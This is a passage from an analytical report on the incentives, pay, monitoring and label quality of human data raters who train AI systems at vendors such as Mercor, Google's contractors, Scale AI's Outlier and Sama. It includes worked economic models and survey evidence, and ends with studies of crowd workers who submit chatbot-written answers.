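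A larger problem is that Mercor removes people for being slow. One writer saw colleagues mention that a task had run over its allotted time, and the next day they were gone. If careful work takes longer, a careful rater also risks dismissal. In the earlier example, the job would last 50 more batches and a careless batch had a 10% chance of being caught. If careful raters never lose the job for slowness, a wage of $16 is enough to make care worthwhile. If they lose it after 4% of batches, the wage has to rise to $20, and at 8% it has to be $40. At 10%, careful and careless raters are equally likely to lose the job, so no wage is high enough.

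Beyond that point, higher pay gives raters more reason to hurry. The writer who switched off his timer worked carefully and still looked fast, but only because he did the extra work unpaid. A developer could easily mistake his recorded times for evidence that the time allowance was reasonable.

### Skill and effort among expensive experts

High pay for an expert isn't necessarily an efficiency wage. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour and could earn $390 elsewhere would lose $10 an hour if dismissed, while a copywriter who earns $45 and could earn $25 elsewhere would lose $20. The lawyer's rate is mainly what it takes to hire a lawyer, and the copywriter may have more reason to be careful.

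The developer hopes to get skill for the $400, and skill can matter more than incentives. Rydval and Ortmann, in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, reanalysed the scores from the Haifa test. The median student answered 37 questions correctly in the group on 1 shekel and 24 in the group on 0.1 shekels, a gap of 13. But scores also differed a lot among students on the same pay. In the 1-shekel group, a student a quarter of the way up the ranking scored 28 and one three quarters of the way up scored 41, also a gap of 13. The best student in that group scored 32 more than the worst.

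Rydval and Ortmann attribute differences within a pay group to ability and differences between groups to effort. But they had no separate measure of ability, so a student who tried harder than others on the same pay would count as more able. They argue that effort is unlikely to vary much among people with the same incentives, but raters on the same pay can differ considerably in conscientiousness.

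Two studies suggest that skill and incentives reinforce each other. In one, higher pay improved decisions only among people who did well on a test of perception. In the other, more able students responded more strongly to higher stakes, although the researcher introduced competition at the same time. If the same is true of raters, a quality bonus would improve ratings more among people who know the subject, and would do very little to improve the ratings of someone who can't follow a medical argument.

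None of this establishes that the highest-paid raters of 2026 give better labels. Advertised pay rates are poor evidence, since AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying vendor typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same category of work. A category that broad could include people with very different qualifications, and the job boards don't report label quality.

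A developer could separate the effects of skill and effort by giving the same medical comparisons to doctors and general raters, then checking their labels against reference answers from an independent panel of doctors. Within each group, it would offer a randomly chosen half a higher rate. If the doctors did better at both rates, that would be evidence that skill matters. If the higher rate improved labels within a group, that would show that higher pay also increases effort.

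## Low-paid raters on time targets at Google's contractors

The people who rate Google's search results and chatbot answers earn far less than the lawyers and physicists who train AI models, and many have only a few minutes for each task. They work for Google through contractors such as Appen, Accenture, Telus and GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, linked Google to 15 data-work vendors.

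### Three minutes to check an answer

In May 2023, Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in 180 countries and territories. Two months later, Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, used internal documents and interviews with raters to describe their work on the chatbot. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. Without special expertise, raters assessed answers on subjects from state laws to medication doses, sometimes with a three-minute deadline, in which time a rater paid $14 an hour earns 70 cents.

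Google's instructions were hard to reconcile. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", but they could rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search. When they judged helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". The guidelines classed it as a minor error when a sample answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Another example was about doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and a wrong dose could hurt someone.

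A rater who follows these instructions will let some false statements through, and an auditor who checks every fact would call that rater careless. But Google may have wanted quick judgements and accepted the errors, like the developer in the earlier example that knowingly buys careless labels. Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It also said that ratings didn't directly affect Bard's output and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy.

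Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen didn't respond to Alba's requests for comment, and Accenture declined to discuss its clients.

In June 2023, Appen dismissed six raters, citing "business conditions", shortly after emailing them to offer bonuses for working longer hours. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen had fired them for organising, and Appen reinstated them before the end of the month. Google called the dispute a matter between Appen and its workers. It said more generally that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers set the workers' pay, hours and tasks.

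### What 160 data workers reported

The most detailed account of this work since then is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced in September. The union organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the results cover more than Google's raters.

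| Subject | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week |
| Standards for keeping the job | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Target times | 69% had them, and more than half of these said the targets were often too short for accurate work |
| Training | 26% received no pay for it |
| Tests to qualify for work | 53% received no pay for them |
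| Suspensions | 31% had experienced one, in most cases without pay |

The researchers recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks, after a trial run with union members. People with grievances were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are not a reliable estimate of how common these conditions are among all US raters. The summary's claim that 87% of workers regularly get tasks they lack the training for is also rather strong, because that figure includes 37% who said this happened at least once a month. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

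The hourly rate also overstates what some people earn. A quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour.

Time targets can also cut pay. A Telus rater described checking whether a YouTube video broke the rules. The video might last three hours, but raters were allowed five minutes, and a rater who spent ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, that rater would earn $1.17 for the video, or effectively $7 an hour.

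### An hour split between speed and accuracy

A rater can use each minute either to get through more tasks or to get more of them right. The vendor's software records the number of tasks exactly, but measuring accuracy takes an audit. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs like this, in which the employer can measure one part of the work much better than another. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects students' curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't cover.

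Suppose a rater compares pairs of chatbot answers that read equally well, but one answer in each pair contains a factual error. Reading a pair and choosing an answer takes two minutes. Checking the facts takes four more, and without the check the rater is right only half the time. The table shows what the rater can do in an hour. The last two columns give the value of the labels, which grows with the square of care under the earlier rule, and the rater's earnings at 50 cents a label.

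| Minutes reading and choosing | Minutes checking facts | Labels | Share checked | Worth in careful labels | Pay at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 100% | 10 | $5.00 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 3.75 | $7.50 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 25% | 1.25 | $10.00 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 0 | $15.00 |

The rater earns most by checking nothing, and the developer then pays $15 for 30 worthless labels. With a flat wage of $15 an hour, the rater has no reason to rush. If the developer asks the rater to check every fact, and the rater doesn't mind how they spend the hour, the same $15 buys ten careful labels.

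Lowering the piece rate wouldn't help. Even if the developer paid the flat wage plus one cent per label, the rater would earn 30 cents extra by checking nothing and 10 cents extra by checking everything. Holmström and Milgrom proved more generally that if measured and unmeasured work compete for the same attention, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract is a flat wage, even for workers who don't mind risk. In Holmström's 1979 model, where the agent has only one kind of effort to choose, the employer should use any free signal of that effort. Here the developer does best to ignore the task count when setting pay, even though the software can measure it perfectly.

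The result holds only if people will do some work without being paid for each piece. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to a point and need incentives only to do more than that. A rater who willingly works for 45 minutes of each hour would still produce 7.5 careful labels on a flat wage, but none on the piece rate.

In practice, a rater may not give up a full minute of checking for every extra minute spent on speed. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward for speed, α, then comes to

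α = B_s − k × B_a

B_s and B_a are the values to the developer of a little more attention to speed and to accuracy, respectively, and k is how much attention the rater takes away from accuracy for each unit added to speed. If B_s is $1, B_a is $2 and k is 0.25, the best reward for speed is 50 cents. It falls to zero at k = 0.5, and above that the developer should pay raters less for going faster.

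Time targets can turn an hourly wage into a piece rate, as they do at Mercor. This matters for Google's raters, who mostly earn an hourly wage, which resembles the contract that works best in the model. If a vendor pays $15 an hour, allows two minutes for each pair and doesn't pay for extra time, a rater earns 50 cents a pair, the same as in the table.

Vendors are under pressure too. A rater at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, recalled the head of the Google rating projects telling workers, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that the firm hadn't yet secured the project. Google can compare vendors' times more easily than their accuracy, so a vendor that wants a contract has reason to promise speed.

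Measuring accuracy better would make it safer to reward speed. Holmström and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay piece rates often also monitor quality closely. One Telus rater described weekly scores on quality-control tasks, so the company does check quality. But most of the workers surveyed found the standards unclear, and raters who know their time target but not what counts as a good answer will probably focus on meeting the target.

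In the model, employers also do better when they put easily measured tasks in one job and those that are hard to measure in another. A vendor could set time targets for raters who check formatting, and pay those who check facts a flat wage without targets.

There is a case for timers, however, because many raters work from home and some of them would do less without one. Holmström and Milgrom predict stronger performance pay for people who work from home, because their employers can't easily keep them from doing other things.

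### Low pay and sudden layoffs

Low pay may weaken the threat of dismissal. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum wage was $13.75. If he could quickly find another job at the minimum wage, losing this one would cost him 25 cents an hour. But 34% of the survey's respondents had a disability, and some raters said they couldn't manage a job outside the home, so they have much more to lose if they are dismissed.

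Fear of dismissal encourages care only if careful raters are more likely to keep their jobs. One rater with a PhD said that "people were randomly let go" whether or not they worked well. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers early that year. It also found that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to a WIRED investigation summarised by Goreja (2025). Most worked for GlobalLogic. Many said the layoffs were linked to their complaints about pay and conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* adds an allegation that the company had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. Earlier that year, a team leader named Levario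 filed a complaint about a new GlobalLogic policy on "social spaces". He told Fortune (2025) that the company introduced it after he circulated a union survey about pay.

If layoffs don't depend on the quality of raters' work, they weaken incentives just as shorter projects do, because raters have less future pay to protect.

In 2023, people who rate Google search results won their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. Everyone received it however well they worked, so the simple model predicts no effect on care, while the efficiency-wage model predicts some. A vendor could have tested this by comparing quality scores before and after the rise, but the union's account gives only the wages.

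Sama, OpenAI's vendor in Kenya, paid much less. TIME revealed in 2023 that it typically paid workers under $2 an hour to label text, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Some took home as little as $1.32 an hour, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The workers read tens of thousands of passages, including descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to detect and filter out such text. The participation constraint helps explain how a vendor can fill these jobs, since the pay only has to beat the worker's next-best option, however bad that is. It doesn't explain how accurate the labels were or how the work affected the workers.

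In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada discusses his book on platforms that pay data workers by the task. He studied Venezuelans who did data work during their country's economic collapse, and he argues that similar terms have since spread to better-qualified workers, even doctors and lawyers. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reported on December 2 that a new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to link data workers' campaigns in different countries.

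### Poor labels from raters who are trying

Raters and labour researchers often blame bad labels on vague instructions, too little time and unfamiliar subjects rather than on shirking. The explanation about time fits the multitask model, which predicts that people will skimp on accuracy to meet a tight target. The other two explanations are a more serious challenge to the economic account, because extra effort can't make up for vague instructions or missing knowledge.

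A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that vendors often revised instructions three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the variety of answers that came up. Suppose the instructions are ambiguous for 30% of items, and on those items a careful rater picks the auditor's interpretation half the time. Even with no other mistakes, that rater would average 85%. No bonus could raise that to 97%, and auditors would penalize careful raters for guessing the intended interpretation wrong.

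Until December 2024, Google's guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google then told GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip such prompts and should instead rate the parts they understood.

Suppose a rater has a care level of 0.9 on familiar subjects but can only guess on 200 of 1,000 prompts. If the rater skips those 200, the other 800 labels are worth as much as 648 perfectly careful ones. If the rater has to answer them all, the average care level falls to 0.72 and the 1,000 labels are worth about 518. The developer gets 25% more labels, but their total value is 20% lower, even though the rater is working just as hard.

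In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. This is reasonable, since people without medical training can tell when a medical answer is badly organised. Google also said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. But if most non-experts make the same mistake, the aggregate ratings could still lead Google to keep the worse of two versions.

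Some of these raters are highly qualified but do tasks that don't match their expertise. Technology companies recruited hundreds of humanities academics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*. A biologist with a PhD told the union's researchers that his or her vendor had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but then gave those experts almost entirely the same work as everyone else. Matching such raters to tasks in their fields would probably improve their labels more than a bonus would.

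Managers may also tell raters to take shortcuts. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told him to ask Gemini when he didn't know something, because an hour of independent research would produce too few ratings. A rater who follows that instruction is not shirking, even if the label is poor.

None of these accounts measures how accurate the labels were. Raters who skim have good reason to blame the time targets, and few are likely to volunteer for an interview about their own carelessness. The testimony is strong evidence that working conditions stop some raters from doing careful work, but it can't show what share of the bad labels those conditions explain.

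A vendor could find out why raters make mistakes by changing one condition at a time for randomly chosen raters, using items with trusted answers. One group could be offered a bonus for accuracy within the usual three minutes. If their labels improved, they could have been taking more care before. A second group could get six minutes at the same hourly wage, with no bonus. If their labels improved, the time limit was part of the problem, either because three minutes was too short or because raters had been rushing to protect their jobs. The first group's results would help separate these explanations, because a bonus won't help much if raters can't finish the checks in three minutes. If neither change helped, the vendor could test clearer instructions and raters who know the subject.

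Existing records might help distinguish shirking from unclear rules before anyone runs an experiment. A rater who isn't reading will make mistakes on all kinds of items, while an unclear rule will lead otherwise accurate raters to make mistakes on the same few. Raters who share shortcuts can also make mistakes on the same items, so someone would have to look at the items themselves. The earlier finding in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, that quality depends more on the item and the rule than on the person, fits the raters' account better than it fits shirking.

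Giving raters more time may cost less than the errors it would prevent. At $14 an hour, allowing six minutes instead of three adds 70 cents to each label's cost. Since a label's worth grows with the square of the rater's care, doubling its cost pays off if care rises by more than about 41%, for example from 0.6 to 0.85. A smaller improvement could be enough if the extra time also stops raters from falling back on the same shortcut.

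## Spam and surveillance at Scale AI

Google's raters blamed short deadlines and vague instructions for many of their mistakes. On another Google project, run by Scale AI, some contractors submitted gibberish and still got paid. Scale often hadn't checked whether these contractors could do the work, so a quality bonus or a longer deadline wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### The Bulba Experts project

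Specialists in various fields were supposed to staff Bulba Experts, a programme Scale set up to train Google's AI systems. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an investigation based on Scale's internal documents. Sam Blum of Inc. found that unqualified contractors had flooded the project with "spammy behavior", according to Techmeme's *Internal docs*. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that the trouble ran from March 2023 to April 2024 and that the documents defined spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

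The contractors worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms that Scale owns. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed contributors' work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. The manager recalled that Scale's allocations team once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Reviewers couldn't catch them all, so many got paid. Some of those they caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

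Scale spokesman Joe Osborne told the magazine Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery, according to his statement as reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). His reply and the contractors' accounts can both be true, because Scale may have paid for spam but removed it before delivery, losing money but keeping Google's data clean.

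None of these accounts gives an error rate for the data Google received or measures any effect on its models. Landymore wonders whether the spam helps explain mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, but has no evidence that it does. Wrong information in fluent prose is more worrying than gibberish, which a reviewer can spot at a glance. Contributors who copy from the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes.

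### Who is behind the account

In the simple model of moral hazard, the principal knows who the agent is but can't see how hard they work. At Bulba Experts, Scale also didn't know what kind of agent it had hired, a problem economists call hidden type. For example, someone registered as a physicist might never have studied physics.

Good pay makes this problem worse. Suppose a vendor pays $15 for each accepted answer to a physics question. A physicist who spends half an hour on each answer and gets 95% of them accepted earns $28.50 an hour. Someone who knows no physics but pastes in a chatbot's reply every three minutes earns $90 an hour if reviewers accept 30% of the replies. The spammer earns less than the physicist only if reviewers accept fewer than 9.5% of the chatbot's replies. Doubling the price to attract more physicists would double the spammer's earnings too.

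The threat of dismissal is also weaker if raters can come back. In the earlier efficiency-wage example, skipping care saved a rater $5 a batch and carried a 10% risk of dismissal, so the job had to be worth at least $50 to the rater for the threat to work. But a rater who can return at once under another name loses only the price of a new account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. One man offered access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. At that price, a 10% risk of dismissal costs a rater an average of $2.50 a batch, which is less than the $5 saved. Higher wages wouldn't help, because the rater would earn them on the replacement account too.

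Not every offer is real. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one seller $100 for a European account and never received it.

Accounts registered in rich countries are worth more because Outlier sets pay by country. Some owners let a hired "tasker" elsewhere do the work and split the wage. One tasker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Under the 90/50 audit, a tasker on half pay gets $12.50 of a $25 bonus, so working carefully raises his expected pay by only $5. That isn't enough if he values the effort at $10, as the rater in the example did, but it may be enough if low local wages make his time worth less. So work done under a false name isn't necessarily bad. The tasker in Kenya said he avoided trouble by submitting good work, and that careless people got their accounts suspended.

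Scale's memos and guidelines called for removing or turning away contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A contributor's country is easy to check but is weak evidence of whether that person will send in spam. Suppose 30% of contributors from one country send in spam, compared with 10% elsewhere. Banning the country would remove seven honest people for every three spammers. The spammers may also be more likely to return, since they have fewer scruples about using someone else's account. The reporters talked to six would-be taskers in Kenya, where Remotasks had closed in March 2024, and those they asked said they could get around Outlier's location checks.

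Testing knowledge directly would work better. Suppose half of the applicants are real physicists, and a short interview with a physicist passes 90% of them and 10% of the others. Then 90% of the people who pass are qualified. Requiring a second, independent interview raises that to almost 99%, but the two interviews together turn away 19% of the real physicists. An applicant can also pass both interviews and then hand the account to someone else, so vendors have a reason to keep checking identity after they hire.

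### What a vendor earns from lax checks

Google couldn't see how Scale chose its contributors. Casilli writes in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that Scale presented itself as a premium alternative to cheap data labelling. A vendor that promises premium work is also an agent, and it may benefit from not checking its contributors too closely.

Suppose a developer pays the vendor $10 for each answer, and the vendor pays the rater $6 of that. One answer in five is spam. The vendor can check an answer for $1, and it doesn't pay the rater for spam it finds. If the developer finds spam after delivery, the vendor has to refund the $10 but has already paid the rater.

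Checking 100 answers costs the vendor $100, plus $80 in lost margin because the 20 spam answers it removes would have earned $4 each. The vendor therefore gains from checking only if this avoids more than $180 in refunds, which means the developer would have to find more than 18 of the 20 spam answers itself. If the vendor kept $2 of each $10 instead of $4, the developer would have to find more than 14. If the vendor kept $5 or more, it would never gain by checking, even if the developer found all 20.

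A real vendor would start with its most suspicious accounts, where each check finds more spam. If the developer catches 60% of spam, a vendor with a $4 margin gains from auditing an account only when more than half of its answers are spam, compared with more than a quarter for a vendor with a $2 margin. The vendor with the higher margin audits less because it loses more on each rejected answer.

The developer can correct this with a penalty larger than a refund. If it finds only a tenth of the spam, it has to charge the vendor with the $4 margin at least $90 for each spam answer found, or checking everything won't be worthwhile for the vendor. A developer that does no checks of its own can't impose any penalty.

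The margin matters in this example because the vendor loses a sale whenever the developer rejects an answer. If the vendor had plenty of spare raters and the developer wanted a fixed number of answers, the vendor could replace each rejected answer and still earn its margin. It would then check every answer once the developer found about 63% of the spam, whatever the margin. Landymore describes Scale as struggling to meet a huge client's demands, and a vendor in that position has few spare raters.

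None of this proves that Scale tolerated spam to protect its profit margin. A vendor also has a reason to deliver clean data, because doing so helps it win the next contract. Google stopped working with Scale, but Landymore links the break to Meta's purchase of 49% of the company rather than to spam.

The work can pass through more intermediaries. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* quotes Casilli's example of an American company that hires a Chinese platform, which hires a Japanese one, which hires a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. If each of the three platforms kept a fifth of what it received, the developer would have to pay about $49 for the rater to get a $25 bonus. The developer would also rely on three sets of checks that it can't see.

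### Bonuses for volume

Outlier's terms give raters reasons to hurry. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, reports on a study of the platform based on 35 interviews with workers in Europe. The study was done by DiPLab, a research group on platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical investigations for workers. Outlier releases tasks in batches that many people can see at once, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Waiting is unpaid. Workers usually had about 20 minutes to finish a task and got half pay if they ran over. They remembered recruitment adverts promising $30 to $40 an hour, but their average income was about €1,200 a month.

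At $30 an hour, a 20-minute task pays $10. Suppose five more minutes of checking would raise the chance that a reviewer accepts the answer from 70% to 95%. A rater who stops at 20 minutes can expect to earn $7 on average, while one who keeps checking can expect $4.75. Under the rule, extra checking lowers the rater's expected pay even though it makes the reviewer more likely to accept the answer.

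Some bonuses depended on volume as well. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that the platform offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes for each task. For a rater who has finished 190 tasks and has little time left, the bonus works out to $10 to $20 for each of the last ten, on top of ordinary pay. A vendor that offers such a bonus needs strict quality checks, because the easiest way to reach the target is to skip the reading.

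### Watching the raters

Outlier has since told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the platform had begun banning far more people. A man in Kenya who ran a team of taskers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These checks make a banned account harder to replace, so the threat of dismissal regains some of its force.

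*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice about screen monitoring that Scale issued in August 2026. On some projects, a tool captures the rater's screen about once a minute and may record video. The images can include private messages or other browser tabs. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days but can keep video for 90. Raters may refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

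Such images can show that a rater has a chatbot open. They are less useful for judging attention, because an answer looks the same on the screen whether or not the rater is reading it.

Part of the burden of monitoring falls on raters, and the vendor can easily ignore it. In the earlier example, a reliable timing log let the developer cut average pay for a careful batch from $22.50 to $17.61. Suppose screen capture allows the same cut, and the rater would give up $2 a batch to avoid being recorded. The rater still takes the job, because the rent of $2.61 exceeds the $2 burden. The developer saves $4.89 and the rater loses $6.89. The labels are no better, because the rater was already working carefully, so the monitoring causes a net loss of $2 a batch.

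Monitoring does create value if it leads the developer to buy care it would otherwise find too expensive. Without the log, careful labels cost $17.50 more per batch than careless ones, so a developer that valued care at $15 a batch would buy careless labels. With the log, careful labels cost only $12.61 more, so the developer buys them. The care is worth $5 more to the developer than it costs the rater, which leaves a gain of $3 after subtracting $2 for the rater's dislike of being watched.

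False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Scale's notice allows it to suspend an account or withhold pay after an automated detection, in severe cases based on a single image. Monitoring a rater for 20 hours a week produces about 60,000 images in 50 weeks. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, the rater would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A human reviewer might clear most false alarms, but a rater who expects some wrongful bans has less reason to work carefully to keep the job.

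Scale has banned people by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of the company's project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale had sorted contractors into groups such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and had recorded pay disputes and people who were "mistakenly banned". A contractor put on the wrong list could lose work and reputation.

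### The complaints to European regulators

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group says in its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Each complaint concerns one worker (Rijo 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*), so the five complaints don't show how many others Scale tracked in the same way.

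The first grievance is about trackers, small programs on the website that pass on data about its users. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, up to 19 of them monitored people while they worked. Some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. noyb also alleges that details reached TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Its lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

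The second grievance is that workers repeatedly had to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company called Persona. The third is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and needs the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said contributors turn on the screen-recording tool themselves. No regulator had established any wrongdoing by 3 November, when Popular AI published its account.

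Scale's reasons are somewhat persuasive after Bulba Experts. An identity check at sign-up can't reveal that the owner later handed the account to a tasker, so a vendor has a reason to repeat the check. According to Popular AI's description of Outlier's privacy policy, Scale also shares some personal data with advertising networks for marketing. Scale's reasons don't explain why such a network would need to know what a rater is working on. Holmström's informativeness principle doesn't justify the sharing either, since sending data to advertisers gives the vendor no evidence of how the rater worked.

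Consent is also a weaker defence of monitoring than it sounds. In the screen-capture example, the rater accepted monitoring that made them $6.89 worse off because the job was still slightly better than the alternative. Popular AI points out that Scale justifies screen monitoring under the GDPR by claiming a "legitimate interest" rather than consent. A regulator would have to weigh that interest against the worker's rights.

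### When raters can't trust the vendor to pay

A bonus motivates raters only if they expect to receive it. Landymore writes that many workers have accused Scale of wage theft. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said training and meetings were mostly unpaid. One in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour once all the unpaid time was included, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. These are individual estimates, and the dispute is partly about which hours count as work.

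Unpaid training mainly affects whether people take the job and stay in it, while unfair rejection of finished work affects how carefully they do it. In the example with a $25 bonus, care was worth exactly the $10 it cost the rater. If the rater believes that the vendor will reject a fifth of good batches, care is worth only $8, and the rater does better by skipping it.

Raising the bonus to $31.25 could restore the incentive only if raters trusted the vendor to pay it. The larger promise is harder to believe because the vendor grades the audit, raters can't see the result, and each batch the vendor fails would save it $31.25 instead of $25. Ho and colleagues found that fear of rejection could make crowdworkers more careful, but it works only on people who expect careful work to be accepted.

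A vendor can remove its incentive to fail raters unfairly by fixing the total payment in advance. Suppose it sets aside $225 for every ten raters and divides the money equally among those who pass. It then pays $225 however many it fails. If all ten work carefully, a rater who passes still receives $25 on average. The raters would need proof that the vendor had paid out the whole sum, and they would have to accept that a colleague's success lowers their own share.

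The developer can also help, because it knows which answers it received. It could require the vendor to pay the rater for every answer the vendor delivers, and check by comparing deliveries with payments. The vendor could still refuse to pay for spam, but it couldn't sell an answer it had refused to pay for.

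## Raters who pass on an AI's answer

A rater who pastes a question into a chatbot and submits the reply saves almost as much effort as one who clicks at random, but is much harder to catch, because the reply will often be right.

### How often paid workers use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how often crowd workers pass on an AI's answer, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It classified 21 as probably AI-written, including 15 as almost certainly so, and they therefore estimated that 33–46% of the summaries were AI-written.

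With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The task also suited chatbots unusually well. A summary took roughly four minutes to write, so the pay came to $15 an hour. A worker who got one from ChatGPT in a minute would have earned $60 an hour.

The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found that about a third of workers on Prolific did the same. Asking workers not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. That similarity would be a problem for a developer paying to learn what different people think, though one that wants good summaries might not mind.

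Later figures vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged on Mechanical Turk may have been careless in other ways, since 41% of participants there came from closely related internet addresses. Flagged participants took longer than the others, if anything, so a minimum time per task would not have caught them.

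When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. The restriction gave workers no new reason to read the questions, and 29% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

The best measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of what people did. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 tasks they had submitted on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share didn't rise over time. The count excludes other chatbots, which most of the workers also used.

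Workers who used ChatGPT ran almost no risk of losing their pay. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones, and paid for all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI. More than half of the assisted submissions included ratings, choices or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen.

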